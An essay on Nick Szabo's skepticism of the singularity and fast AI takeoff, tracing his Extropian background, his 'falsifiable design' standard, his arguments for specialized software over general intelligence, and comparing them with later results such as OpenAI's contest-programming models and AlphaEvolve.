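# Nick Szabo's skepticism of the singularity and fast AI takeoff

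## Who is Nick Szabo, and how did he judge speculative technology?

Nick Szabo is an American computer scientist and legal scholar. He is best known for the idea of the smart contract, an agreement whose terms a computer program carries out, and his design for a digital currency, bit gold, anticipated much of how Bitcoin works. In the 1990s he belonged to the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists centered in California, some of whom expected machines to overtake human intelligence within about twenty years. He later rejected that expectation. Between 2007 and 2012, mostly on his blog Unenumerated, he argued that software built for narrow jobs would outperform any general machine intelligence, that self-improving computers would not set off runaway growth in machine intelligence, and that remote, poorly supported dangers deserve little money or worry.

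Szabo earned a computer science degree from the University of Washington in 1989 and later a law degree from George Washington University, and smart contracts draw on both fields. *Smart Contracts* (Szabo, 1996), a partial rewrite of an article from the magazine Extropy, defines one as a set of promises in digital form, together with the protocols by which the parties keep them. His example of a primitive ancestor is the vending machine, which takes coins, dispenses goods and change, and should cost more to break open than the money it holds. Szabo proposed building contract terms into any valuable property that computers control, so that breaking the contract becomes expensive. He added that smart contracts did not imply artificial intelligence. He also warned against discarding the common law of contract, which had taken centuries to evolve. Like the economist Friedrich Hayek, he thought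 that redeveloping it from scratch would take far too much effort.

Szabo designed bit gold in 1998. He told the podcaster Peter McCormack, in *Nick Szabo on Cypherpunks, Money and Bitcoin* (2019), that the cryptographer David Chaum had already worked out how a central party could issue digital IOUs. Szabo wanted something more like gold, which needs no trusted issuer. In his design, participants spend computing power on puzzles, a public registry credits each solution to its solver, and each solution becomes part of the next puzzle. He never turned the design into working code and told McCormack that he had not rated its chances very highly, so a dislike of long shots does not explain his later impatience with improbable futures.

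### The Extropians and the singularity

Reason's *How 1990s Libertarians Laid the Groundwork for Cryptocurrency* traces the Extropians to Max More, a British philosopher who moved to Los Angeles in 1987, and his fellow graduate student Tom W. Bell. Bell coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, to mean endless improvement. More adopted Hayek's view that progress comes from free people experimenting, with no one in charge. The magazine Extropy began in 1988 with fifty copies, and *The Extropian Creed* dates the email list to 1991 and the first conference to 1994. The Observer (1995) described with some amusement the group's new names, T-shirts and special handshake. *A Double Feature on the Extropians* (2023) counts Szabo among the prominent members, along with the engineer Eric Drexler, the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

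Much of their hope rested on nanotechnology, which Drexler defined as machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. He expected it to cure nearly all disease and reverse aging, since he saw both as cases of atoms in the wrong place. Cryonics, the freezing of the newly dead in the hope that future medicine could revive them, was the fallback for anyone who died too early. Members also looked forward to artificial intelligence, space settlement and uploading, the copying of a mind onto a computer. Szabo shared many of these hopes. He wrote an article for Extropy about settling space, and in 1995 he joined Drexler and five others in estimating when people would have indefinite lifespans and when self-reproducing machines would consume asteroids.

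Writers define the singularity differently, but most mean a point at which machine intelligence changes the world so fast or so much that prediction fails. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge told a NASA symposium in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon after. The usual mechanism proposed for the singularity is an intelligence explosion, an idea that the statistician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. Machines design better machines, which repeat the process and soon far surpass human ability. This is also called a fast takeoff, or "foom", and Hanson and Yudkowsky debated its likelihood in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. Most versions begin with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system able to learn and do most of the intellectual work that people do.

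As early as 1996, Yudkowsky cared more about enhancing intelligence than about nanotechnology, and he wrote in *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* that technologies for doing so were far more powerful. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to speed up the development of AI. He later concluded that a powerful AI would be dangerous unless its builders took great care over its goals. As his views changed, the institute turned to "Friendly AI", his name for an AI whose goals stay good for people.

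Searches turn up no post about AI by Szabo on the Extropians list. The list's early years are hard to search. A member quoted in *Re: Nextropians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) recalled that the list had once admitted only paying members and that its archives were still unpublished.

Some Extropians were skeptics, including Tim May, who had worked at Intel and helped start the cypherpunks, a movement to spread encryption. In comments under a post Szabo wrote about the singularity in 2011, May recalled an essay he had written around 1993 called "Rapture of the Future". At that time, many of his friends around San Francisco expected AIs that design more AIs within twenty years. May did not, and in 2011 he said he had been right and doubted that it would happen in the next thirty years either. He had always questioned who would pay, since each generation of chips needs a more expensive factory, and he thought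 software lagged far behind hardware. He left the Extropians around 1995, having decided that they cared more about living forever than about interesting ideas. May's account may be colored by his satisfaction at having been right, but two papers Szabo wrote in 1994 cite difficulties May had raised about nanotechnology, so he had doubts about at least that subject at the time.

### A sympathetic critic

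In 1994 Szabo was mostly on Drexler's side. In *Theoretical Applied Science*, Szabo (1994) addressed a question that Drexler's followers often heard, which was why they only talked about nanotechnology instead of doing it. He answered that, unlike engineers, who work toward a product, theoretical applied scientists work out what people could and could never build, and leave the building to others. He compared this to theoretical computer science, which starts from an abstract computer, the Turing machine, and establishes which problems are easy, hard or impossible. The new field would start from mature physics. It excluded wormholes, because the physics was too new, and long-range weather forecasting, because that would need a theory that no scientist had.

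Szabo wrote that Drexler's designs needed no new discoveries and that simulation could show with reasonable confidence that such machines would work. Pascal's wager, the argument that a chance of heaven is worth betting on, would have appealed to him more if heaven had come with blueprints and spreadsheets. He thought that anyone who projected climate or population more than fifty years ahead without considering such technology was producing nonsense or worse. He also thought it mattered for private decisions, such as whether to sign up for cryonics.

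Still, he claimed only that nanotechnology could happen and did not predict that it would. He complained of "false optimism" among people who hoped to build Drexler's machines soon. He concluded that the study of future technology deserved a place beside science and engineering, but that nobody should confuse it with either.

In a second, more detailed paper, *Nanotechnology, Self-Reproduction & Agile Manufacturing*, Szabo (1994) examined Drexler's assembler, a molecular robot that could make copies of itself. Drexler had argued that it would copy itself quickly, mainly because its arms could move in many ways and at very high frequency. May objected that counting loosely specified operations is easy. But someone still has to design a machine that works correctly through every physical state between the raw molecules and a finished copy, and there may be trillions of these states.

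Szabo treated an assembler's self-replication as a problem of closing loops. Every part of the assembler must be made by some operation, other parts must carry out that operation, and those parts must be made in turn. The assembler can copy itself only if all these loops close. Closing the last one percent might open more loops than it closes, because one awkward placement of atoms may require a more elaborate arm, which the assembler must then also be able to build. Szabo said it was possible that no arrangement of, say, 10 million carbon atoms could copy itself in practice.

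Szabo drew some evidence from living things. A bacterium runs thousands of chemical reactions and still depends on other organisms for its supplies. The lichen may be the simplest replicator that can support itself, and it grows slowly. Szabo suspected a basic trade-off between generality and speed, similar to one that became central to his case against general AI. He expected fast molecular robots that make one class of product and cannot reproduce. But no one had a good theory of how complex a replicator must be, and early chemistry had somehow produced one, so he allowed that workable designs might be plentiful. He also had hopes for evolutionary algorithms, which vary candidate designs and keep those that score best. He thought that with fast and accurate simulation, they could produce designs more complex than any engineer could create or fully understand.

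### Falsifiable design

Szabo later trusted calculation much less. In *Falsifiable design* (2007), a post on Unenumerated, he called mathematical consistency with physical law "woefully insufficient" to show that a technology will work, except in computer science and the simplest physics. He also listed chemistry among the unpredictable fields, though in 1994 he had grouped it with physics as reliable.

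Szabo was concerned about public money, because hundreds of billions of dollars in research spending over the next decade would depend on guesses about future technology, and those guesses differed widely. Some climate forecasters looked centuries ahead but barely considered new inventions, while Drexler and the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted runaway progress within a lifetime. Working engineers ignored any design they could not soon build, while futurists checked little more than whether a design was consistent with physics.

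Szabo judged speculative technology by enablement, a test from patent law. To get a patent, an inventor must have something new, non-obvious and useful, and must also describe it fully enough that another engineer in the field could build it and make it work. The engineer may need a large budget, but must not need to do a research project. Patent law accepts less detail in predictable fields such as software and large-scale mechanics, and requires far more in chemistry and biology. Speculative technologies fail this test. No engineer could build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that captures a star's energy, from Freeman Dyson's account of it, or build the assembler from the description in Drexler's book *Nanosystems*.

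Szabo therefore relaxed the requirement. He asked for a description that would enable a research program, even if it enabled nobody to build the device. (Some readers thought he wanted a new kind of legal patent, and he had to explain that it was a thought experiment.) The designer has to supply:

1. an account of how the device would work if someone built it;
2. a map of its uncertainties, meaning every assumption that no laboratory has tested, in enough detail for others to put a probability on each;
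3. a series of experiments to reduce those uncertainties, which would lead toward a working device if they succeeded and would show that the design probably cannot work if they failed.

Szabo held that nobody should give a design any weight in an important decision if it lacks the map and the experiments. He applied this whether the designer lacked skill, would not admit the doubts, or had proposed something too advanced to test yet. He classed all such designs as entertaining science fiction. He exempted computer science, where a proof takes the place of an experiment, and simple physics, where calculation from known laws is enough.

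The Apollo program shows how the exemption works. Long before the landing, engineers could use orbital mechanics to calculate a path to the Moon, and the step from the Redstone rocket to the Saturn was largely a matter of scale. These calculations didn't settle whether anyone could build the engines, but the program depended little on unknown materials or new chemical reactions. Szabo considered Apollo unusual in this respect.

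Judging the assembler takes the full procedure. Its moving parts and control software belong to predictable fields, so Szabo wrote in a comment that what remained was mostly "one big chemical uncertainty" about mechanosynthesis, the building of molecules by mechanically placing their atoms. A research program would therefore start with mechanosynthesis. Chemists might try to place one group of atoms, then do it reliably thousands of times, then make one small part, all before anyone budgeted for a factory. Szabo even thought Drexler's proposal might be less uncertain than many renewable energy schemes, which also carry chemical uncertainties. Szabo's 1994 paper suggests that this was generous, because even perfect mechanosynthesis would leave open whether any assembler can close all its loops, and ordinary mechanical engineering does not answer that question.

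One reader gave a more encouraging example, Robert Zubrin's Mars Direct plan for a Mars mission. The step that looked riskiest, making fuel on Mars for the return trip, turned out to be very easy to test.

### Yudkowsky on extrapolation

In the same year, Yudkowsky (2007) defended beliefs of the kind that Szabo wanted to keep out of policy, though he did not mention Szabo. In *Is Molecular Nanotechnology “Scientific”?*, Yudkowsky criticized people who dismissed nanotechnology because no one had ever seen a nanofactory. He pointed out that before the Wright brothers, one could have said that all flying machines crash, but a quantitative theory of aerodynamics would have explained those crashes and also predicted that the Wrights' machine would fly. He argued that such a theory should count for more than a pattern in past events, and that a person who rejects the simulation of a molecular gear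 must likewise either find the flaw in it or propose new physics.

Yudkowsky called the nanofactory a best guess rather than an established scientific finding, because nobody had calculated an entire one atom by atom, and abstract reasoning from good theories sometimes goes wrong. He also said it would be irrational to flatly declare nanomachines impossible without an argument from known science.

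So neither man thought the physics settled the matter, but they differed over how to use a best guess before the tests are in. Yudkowsky was writing about belief, while Szabo was writing about expensive decisions and set a standard below which a guess counts for nothing. That standard is hard to defend as it stands, because ignoring a possibility is also a decision. Giving it no weight amounts to setting its probability at zero, yet Szabo himself wanted evaluators to put probabilities on each uncertainty. His caution about whole systems holds up better. A sound simulation of one gear is little evidence that a factory with countless parts would work, as Yudkowsky conceded. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post added that the physicists who planned the gravitational-wave detector LIGO had extended curves already established by experiment, and that Drexler had no such curves for his motors.

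### What would a claim about AGI have to show?

Szabo did not apply the method to AI in 2007. His exemption for computer science does not cover AGI, because it was for mathematical proofs, such as a proof of how an algorithm's running time grows with its input. The claims that a machine will do most human intellectual work and that it will rapidly design its own successors are not theorems about any particular program. They depend on data, chips, money and the behavior of the physical world, and in 2007 there was no candidate program to prove anything about. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart, compared nanotechnology to flight in 1900 and AI to flight in 1200, since intelligence existed but no one understood it. Years later, Stuart said that his own research had made him more hopeful.

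An advocate of AGI would therefore need to provide the same map as Drexler. The map would have to cover whether skill at one kind of task carries over to others without new engineering, whether each improvement an AI makes to itself makes the next one easier or harder to find, and how much of the work must wait for new chips or slow laboratory experiments. Researchers could test all of these. For example, they could let a system revise its own learning procedure several times and measure whether the gains grow or shrink. The forecaster would say beforehand which result would count against an intelligence explosion.

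An intelligence explosion is difficult to test for in advance. Shrinking gains at one level of ability do not show what would happen at a much higher level, and the only conclusive test may be the explosion itself. *Falsifiable design* excludes claims that nobody can test yet from serious decisions. If such a claim promises a benefit, this rule causes some delay. If it warns of a disaster, the test may come too late to be useful, which was the worry behind Friendly AI. Szabo later answered that people can invent an unlimited number of such disasters, so those who ask for money must first show why theirs is probable.

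## Why did Szabo expect specialized software to beat general intelligence?

Szabo's main reason for doubting that AGI would matter was economic. In his 2011 post about the singularity, he wrote that people had been moving human intelligence into machines piece by piece for centuries. Mechanical calculators took over arithmetic. Vacuum tubes did Boolean logic, the mainframes of the 1950s and 1960s did accounting and linear algebra, and later Xerox PARC, Apple and Adobe turned typesetting into software. Each of these skills had its own period of exponential growth, but intelligence in general had none. At the start of the twentieth century, mental arithmetic was a leading sign of intelligence. Machines now do quadrillions of sums for each one a person does, and this rarely bothers anyone.

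Szabo expected this pattern to continue because of the division of labor. On the forum LessWrong, where he posted as nickLW, he cited Adam Smith's point that labor divides more finely as the market grows. He imagined quadrillions of programs, each far better than any person at one task and incompetent at everything else. He thought an AGI would have to compete with the best of these programs at every job and would lose badly, in war as well as in the market. He also concluded that any serious danger an AGI might pose would come from specialized software long before, and on a much larger scale.

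Szabo denied that the human mind is general, even though one person can learn to cook, argue a case in court and repair a car. Many animals and machines sense and compute things that people cannot. He described the mind as a collection of special-purpose techniques, some of which come from genes and others from parents, school and work. Most of what people acquire from those outside sources is information that somebody else already had. People rarely discover new rules from raw data, which is what a computer scientist would call learning, and they do it only in particular settings, as when a child picks up a language from examples. Even a perfect copy of a human mind on a computer would therefore not count as general intelligence.

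This is a very demanding standard for generality. AGI in the usual sense only has to do most of the intellectual work that people do, and a large enough collection of special-purpose techniques could do that. The comparison with the economy has a similar weakness. A surgeon and an accountant do different jobs, but they started with much the same kind of brain and differ mainly in training. The division of labor is good evidence that specialized training is useful, but weaker evidence that each job needs its own kind of mind.

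### AIXI and its running time

Szabo also argued from computer science, using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal general learner. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent that at each step takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime. If the agent knew the probabilities that govern its environment, it could calculate which action has the highest expected reward.

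AIXI is an agent that does not know these probabilities and assumes only that some computer program could produce them. It considers every program that fits what it has seen so far and gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so simpler explanations count more. It then takes the action with the best expected reward across the weighted programs. No real computer can do this, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will finish running.

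Hutter therefore defined a time-bounded version, AIXItl. It considers only policies (programs that choose actions) that are at most l bits long and take at most time t per step. Hutter's shorter paper *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* describes how the system first searches for proofs that particular policies never overstate their expected reward. At each step, it then runs those policies and follows the one with the highest expected reward. There are about 2^l possible policies, so the time per step grows as t × 2^l.

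For l = 100, 2^l is about 1.27 × 10^30. A computer that ran a billion billion policies every second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action. A hundred bits is roughly twelve characters of text, far too short for most useful programs. Each additional ten bits would multiply the time by 1,024.

Szabo compared this with ordinary algorithms, which are fast because their designers know something about the problem. For example, a program that knows a list of a million names is in alphabetical order can find any name in about twenty steps, by repeatedly cutting the list in half. Without that knowledge it may have to check all million. Szabo pointed out that even the task of breaking public-key encryption grows more slowly than AIXItl's running time. He concluded that the theory of computation proves for intelligence what Smith and Hayek had observed about economies, that specialization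 brings huge advantages. (He described AIXItl's running time as exponential in the size of the environment. In Hutter's formula it is exponential in the length of the policies, and a short policy may be enough for a large environment.)

The calculation proves less than Szabo thought. AIXItl is slow because it starts with no knowledge and has to consider every short program, so its speed doesn't show how fast a learner would be if it started with a lot of knowledge about many subjects. Hutter advised supplying special-purpose algorithms from the beginning to reduce the computation, which is close to Szabo's view. But Hutter also noted that a trainer can give AIXI extra knowledge in its first few steps. If z is that knowledge and μ is the environment, the bound on the agent's total prediction error shrinks to roughly ln 2 × K(μ|z), where K(μ|z) is the length of the shortest program that describes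 μ with the help of z. Good background knowledge makes this number small and reduces the agent's mistakes, but the factor of 2^l in the running time remains.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who had debated Szabo in the comments, later wrote a broader essay on such arguments, *Complexity no Bar to AI*. It is mainly a response to the writer Ramez Naam, who had argued that an AI could not improve itself explosively because most real problems become much harder as they grow. Gwern replied that the prohibitive running times usually apply to exact answers in the worst case, while real systems can accept a good answer in a typical case. In the traveling salesman problem, for example, the goal is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. An exact solution quickly becomes infeasible in the worst case, but researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474%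 of the shortest possible length.

Gwern's list of shortcuts also includes giving up generality. A program that sorts only numbers can be faster than one that sorts anything. So Szabo was right that specializing saves time, but we can't infer from AIXItl's running time how well an imperfect general learner would do.

### Could a general program pay its way?

In the comments under the 2011 post, Gwern suggested that AIXI would specialize on its own. As it gathered observations, it would rule out possible environments, which would narrow its task. Gwern compared this to partial evaluation, a technique that turns a general program into a faster one once some of its inputs are fixed.

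Szabo answered that a general learner would start much too late, because people had already invented a vast number of efficient methods, each suited to particular conditions. It would learn slowly, observe only a tiny part of the world and learn only a tiny part of what it observed, so at best it would become one more specialist among quadrillions.

Gwern then proposed a lower standard, that AIXI would only have to earn more than it cost to run. People understand almost nothing about how their computers work, but they try a program and keep using it if it seems to help, and AIXI could do the same. Gwern thought an existing approximation of AIXI might already be smart enough for paid work such as breaking CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. Szabo thought this example perfectly supported his own view, since an algorithm made for breaking CAPTCHAs would do it vastly better.

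This answer works only if somebody has already written the dedicated algorithm. If a good one exists, running a general program instead wastes computing time. Otherwise, an employer has to choose between using the general program and paying to develop a specialized one. For a rare task, or one that changes every month, development may cost more than the work is worth. Szabo's argument therefore depends on specialized programs being cheap enough to create for nearly every job.

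He also assumed that an AGI would have to learn mostly from its own observations. In the 2011 post he wrote that stores of human knowledge such as Wikipedia were nearly meaningless to a computer. This assumption looks much weaker now, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. They begin with much of the inherited knowledge that, on Szabo's own account, makes people capable, so they don't have to rediscover arithmetic or chemistry from raw data.

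### Who chooses the algorithm?

The argument resumed in August 2012 in a LessWrong thread, *[LINK] Nick Szabo*. One commenter, probably the cryptographer Wei Dai, asked why a general AI would have to compete with specialized algorithms, since it could use one whenever it was available and invent one when it was not. The commenter argued that people who had only specialized programs would have to do the choosing and inventing themselves, and would do it worse than an AI that was smarter than they were. A later LessWrong post credits Dai with a similar argument.

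Szabo replied that choosing algorithms is itself a specialty. Many different programs would do it, because someone who chooses well in one field is often not an expert in another. Markets, not a mind, would choose among those programs, as they do today. He added that such markets were already too complex for any person to understand, and that in this sense the singularity had happened long ago.

The commenter then argued that people still do so many jobs partly because humans are not very good at inventing algorithms. If this is still true when someone creates an AI smarter than any human, such as a copy of the mathematician John von Neumann that runs at ten times human speed, then at a minimum many people would suddenly lose their jobs. At worst, the AI or its owners could take over the world.

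Szabo expected specialized programs to come first, so that by the time anyone built an AGI, it would be "extremely inferior" to the algorithms then available for any particular task, including choosing algorithms. He thought those programs would already have taken every job except those where customers want to deal with a human. When another commenter objected that AGI might come early, Szabo cited the long record of specialization in economics and computer science. That record shows the benefits of specialized tools once people have them, but it is little evidence that inventors will produce all of them before a general one.

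When the commenter asked how confident he was, Szabo said he was not highly confident, but found the case against AGI's importance much stronger than the case for it. This is more modest than his 2011 claim that the contest between general and specialized machines would not even be close.

Someone else in the thread cited the human economy as proof that a general system can do everything existing specialized algorithms can do, since the economy created them and uses them. This commenter imagined software that could replace whatever people still contribute to the economy, and that understood its own design as well as its makers did. If businesses directed by this software did better than those directed by people, a general system would have beaten the specialized ones, and Szabo would have to argue that nobody was likely to build it. If they did worse, he would have to explain what brains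 have that software cannot match. The commenter thought software was more likely to have the advantage, because engineers can redesign and enlarge it much more easily than a brain.

The commenter who was probably Dai also asked why, if specialization is so efficient, animals with more specialized minds hadn't already filled all the niches that humans now occupy. He suggested that specialized algorithms may well be better where they exist, but are hard to produce, whether by evolution or by people. A general learner can do well wherever there is no specialist. Szabo did not answer this point in the thread. He could have said that humans won because they have an unusually large set of specialized techniques, but then a machine with an even larger set might beat humans in the same way.

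*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a LessWrong post from 2014, uses a model to show how specialized AIs could still beat general ones. The model scores an AI from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and multiplies the three scores to get its power. An AI that scores 10 on everything has a power of 1,000. One that scores 20, 20 and 5 has a power of 2,000, and one that scores 100, 5 and 5 has a power of 2,500. If all three cost the same to build, the most lopsided one is the best choice, even though multiplying the scores penalizes low scores.

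Connecting two specialists might not help either. In the post's example, a social expert and a spatial expert work together so badly that the pair scores only 21, 21 and 5. This gives a power of 2,205, less than either expert has alone. The numbers are invented, but they show that the dispute depends on how hard it is to add breadth and how easily specialists can work together. The evidence in 2014 mostly supported Szabo. Machines had mastered chess, won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and driven cars, but each could do little else.

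One commenter replied that people specialize in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering and programming, before evolution has had time to produce specialists in them. Another suggested that general intelligence might be mainly a module for acquiring skills, which isn't very clever by itself but produces other modules suited to particular subjects. If so, a general learner would produce specialists, and much of the competition Szabo expected between the two would disappear.

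### A test in programming contests

OpenAI's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) offers a fairly direct comparison of general and specialized models. OpenAI started with o1, a general language model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In this training, the model tries many solutions and the developers reinforce the successful ones. OpenAI then built a specialized version, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students.

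The company made o1-ioi by training o1 further on hard programming problems and adding a procedure designed for this contest. The system split each problem into its scored parts and wrote 10,000 candidate solutions for each part. It ran the candidates on 256 test inputs it had generated and grouped the candidates that produced the same outputs. It then ranked the groups with a formula the engineers had tuned on earlier olympiads, and submitted the best candidates, starting with the hardest part.

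At the live contest, o1-ioi had ten hours for six problems and could make 50 submissions per problem, under the same rules as the human contestants. It scored 213 points out of 600, close to the middle of the field. Submitting its candidates at random would have scored 156 on average, so the specialized selection procedure added nearly 60 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360, so it often wrote a correct solution but failed to choose it as one of its 50 submissions.

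OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, without a procedure made for the contest. The model received each problem whole and produced about 1,000 solutions, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. OpenAI also tested all three systems on past contests from CodeForces, a competitive programming website that rates its members.

| System | Type | CodeForces rating | IOI 2024 score with 50 submissions |
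|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | General | 1673 | not reported |
| o1-ioi | o1 specialized for contests | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | Newer general model | 2724 | 395.64 |

During training, o3 also developed its own way to check answers. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust, and compared the two programs' outputs. Engineers had built a more elaborate kind of checking into o1-ioi by hand. In 2012 the commenter had raised the possibility that a general system could come up with the specialized method itself, as o3 did. At least within programming, this also weakens Szabo's reply that choosing algorithms is a separate specialty.

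The comparison does not isolate the effect of generality, because OpenAI trained o3 with much more computing power than o1, and the version that took the IOI test had newer training data. OpenAI did check that the data did not contain the contest problems. Programming also suits this sort of training, since a computer can check the answers. The fairest test of specialization in the table is between o1 and o1-ioi, which share the same base model. The specialized o1-ioi won by more than 500 rating points, but o3, a newer general model, then beat it by about 500 more. The skill also carried over to the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, where o3 improved on o1 by 22.8% with no special procedure.

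Developers still build specialized systems. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used a method much like the one OpenAI designed for o1-ioi. Their system generated many solutions, grouped them by behavior, ranked the groups and submitted from each in turn. It reached a gold-medal score at IOI 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, the first time a system had done so with a model that anyone can download. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a model, as well as a procedure, made specifically for IOI 2026. Its developers collected many contest problems, generated examples of reasoning for the model to imitate, and then used reinforcement learning that rewarded code according to how it ran.

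These results support Szabo's view that tuning a system to one job improves its performance. But he pictured specialists as separate inventions that would leave a general system nothing to do, and all of these contest systems started as general language models. Starting from a general model makes a specialist cheaper to build, which helps Szabo's case. It may also shorten the specialist's useful life, because the next general model can overtake it, as o3 overtook o1-ioi. A company considering a specialist therefore has to ask whether it will earn back its cost before that happens.

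## Why did he expect gradual change and no intelligence explosion?

Szabo accepted much of the premise of recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI could improve the process of making AI, so that each gain helps produce the next. In his 2011 post about the singularity, he wrote that computers had helped improve later computers at least since the first compiler, a program that turns readable code into machine instructions. He thought this growth might look exponential or faster for a time, and might speed up the economy. But he expected it to level off, and to reach different kinds of work at different times, so no single moment would count as a "singularity".

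Szabo also thought an unpredictable future would be nothing new. He wrote that the stock market was already a "rolling singularity" in that sense, and asked how many people in the 1440s had imagined a society where most people could read. Gwern replied in the comments that people can predict a good deal about markets, such as their long-run rate of return, while nobody could say whether humans would even exist after Vinge's singularity. The spread of reading, though surprising, did not put human survival in doubt.

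Whether self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how each gain compares in size with the one before. If a 10% improvement enables one of 5%, then one of 2.5%, and so on, the gains add up to only about 20%. If each gain is at least as large as the last, they keep adding up until something outside the process stops them. Computers could therefore help design better computers for decades without an intelligence explosion, and Szabo had several reasons to expect the gains to shrink.

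### How close are the physical limits?

Computers need matter, and nothing travels faster than light. A civilization expanding in every direction can reach at most a sphere whose radius grows at the speed of light, so the matter available for computing grows at most with the cube of time. Szabo expected much slower growth, because space is mostly empty. Between year 100 and year 200, a quantity that grows with the cube of time increases eightfold, while one that doubles every year increases by a factor of about 10^30. Without new physics, exponential growth in computing must therefore become an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and levels off as it nears a limit.

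Gwern accepted this but thought the limit was "so ridiculously high that it might as well be infinite". He cited *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, in which the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system to change from one distinguishable state to another, and this time is shorter for systems with more energy. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ logical operations per second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. For all the energy in a kilogram of matter, about 9 × 10^16 joules, the limit is 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

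A machine that does 10^18 operations per second would have to become 5.4 × 10^32 times as fast to reach this limit. That is about 109 doublings, which would take nearly 220 years at one doubling every two years.

Lloyd warned that nobody may ever reach the limit. The computer's memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, and correcting its errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. He estimated 10^40 operations per second for a kilogram of ordinary matter, which still leaves about 73 doublings. An intelligence explosion would only require machines to far exceed human ability before growth leveled off, and the cube law does not rule this out.

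Szabo replied that practical limits come long before the ultimate ones, and that processor speeds had already fallen behind Moore's law. In the same comments, Tim May explained that faster switching used so much power that chipmakers had settled for about 3 to 3.5 gigahertz and added more cores instead. He also said that a leading chip factory had cost less than $20 million around 1970 and by then cost more than $5 billion, and he doubted that people would buy enough game consoles and other devices to pay for the next factories. These are better objections than the cube law, because they concern the next few decades. But May did not foresee that AI developers would become major buyers of advanced chips.

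Szabo also expected skill to grow more slowly than hardware, because learning curves are typically logarithmic. If skill rises with the logarithm of computing power, each doubling of power adds the same amount of skill, so exponential growth in hardware produces only steady progress. His example was ELIZA, an early chatbot that fooled some people. Computing power had doubled many times since then, but he thought the share of people who could tell they were talking to a chatbot had probably not changed much. Language models now converse far better than ELIZA did, which weakens the example. Steady progress can also add up to large gains if hardware keeps improving.

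### Would a copied brain be a shortcut?

Szabo thought it was probably impossible in practice to run a copy of a human brain without understanding how it thinks, even with a lot of computing power. He extended an argument by the writer Timothy B. Lee, who distinguished simulation from emulation. A simulation of the weather can leave things out and still be useful, but an emulation, such as one that lets a new computer run software written for an old one, has to reproduce everything that affects the result.

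Emulation works for computers because engineers design them in layers. A program depends on the instructions its processor accepts, so an emulator can reproduce those instructions and ignore the transistors that carried them out. Engineers need such layers to understand their designs and explain them to each other, but the brain evolved without that requirement. Szabo therefore saw no reason to expect the brain to have a layer that researchers could copy while ignoring everything beneath it. A faithful copy might require a simulation of the brain's chemistry that no computer could manage.

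A commenter named Emile suggested starting with the fruit fly, which can learn but by his count has only 100,000 neurons. Researchers could use it to check their model of a neuron before moving on to a frog or a rat. Some groups of neurons might behave simply enough for a short program to replace them. Emile also pointed out that brains keep working more or less normally when drugs change how neurons behave, so a copy might not have to be exact. Preserving a particular person would take more precision, but a rougher copy that could do useful work would be enough to disrupt the economy.

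Szabo answered, as usual, that specialized programs would arrive first and outcompete any such copy. His point about layers is a good reason to expect brain emulation to be difficult, but it doesn't apply to AI built in other ways. Lee himself thought engineers could reproduce many of the brain's abilities with their own techniques, and language models are an example.

### Can a program learn what it cannot simulate?

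Szabo had worked extensively with evolutionary algorithms, and he based his most detailed objection on them. These algorithms score each candidate with a fitness function, which is often a simulation. To evolve a circuit, for example, the algorithm has to simulate how electricity flows. If the simulation leaves out something important, the algorithm will produce designs that score well but fail in reality. Szabo thought that, except for very simple systems, simulations usually leave out so much that the results are useless.

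Szabo said that a computer with the right learning algorithm could rediscover Kepler's laws of planetary motion from orbital data in seconds. But John Koza had worked for about twenty years on genetic programming, which evolves programs, and had found about twenty useful inventions, mostly in parts of electronics that are easy to simulate. Szabo expected large improvements in areas that are easy to simulate and much smaller ones elsewhere, with slow progress as simulations got better.

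He then applied this to self-improvement. Genetic programming could in principle evolve a better version of itself, but researchers can find out how well a candidate version will perform only by running it. If each run took an hour, scoring 100 generations of 1,000 candidates would take 100,000 hours, or more than eleven years on one computer.

A thousand computers could finish in just over four days, so this is a problem of cost. Researchers can reduce the cost by using shorter runs or by testing one component at a time. AI research also has an advantage over chemistry or medicine because researchers are designing a program, which a computer can run directly instead of simulating. Szabo's worry about inaccurate simulations therefore applies less to AI research than to most other fields, though it still applies when researchers want to know how a program will behave among people or in a laboratory.

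### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a modern evolutionary algorithm that has improved AI training. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and passes some of the best to Gemini language models, which rewrite them. An automatic evaluator then runs and scores the new versions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls this evaluator the "fitness function", as Szabo did, and says the user typically provides it.

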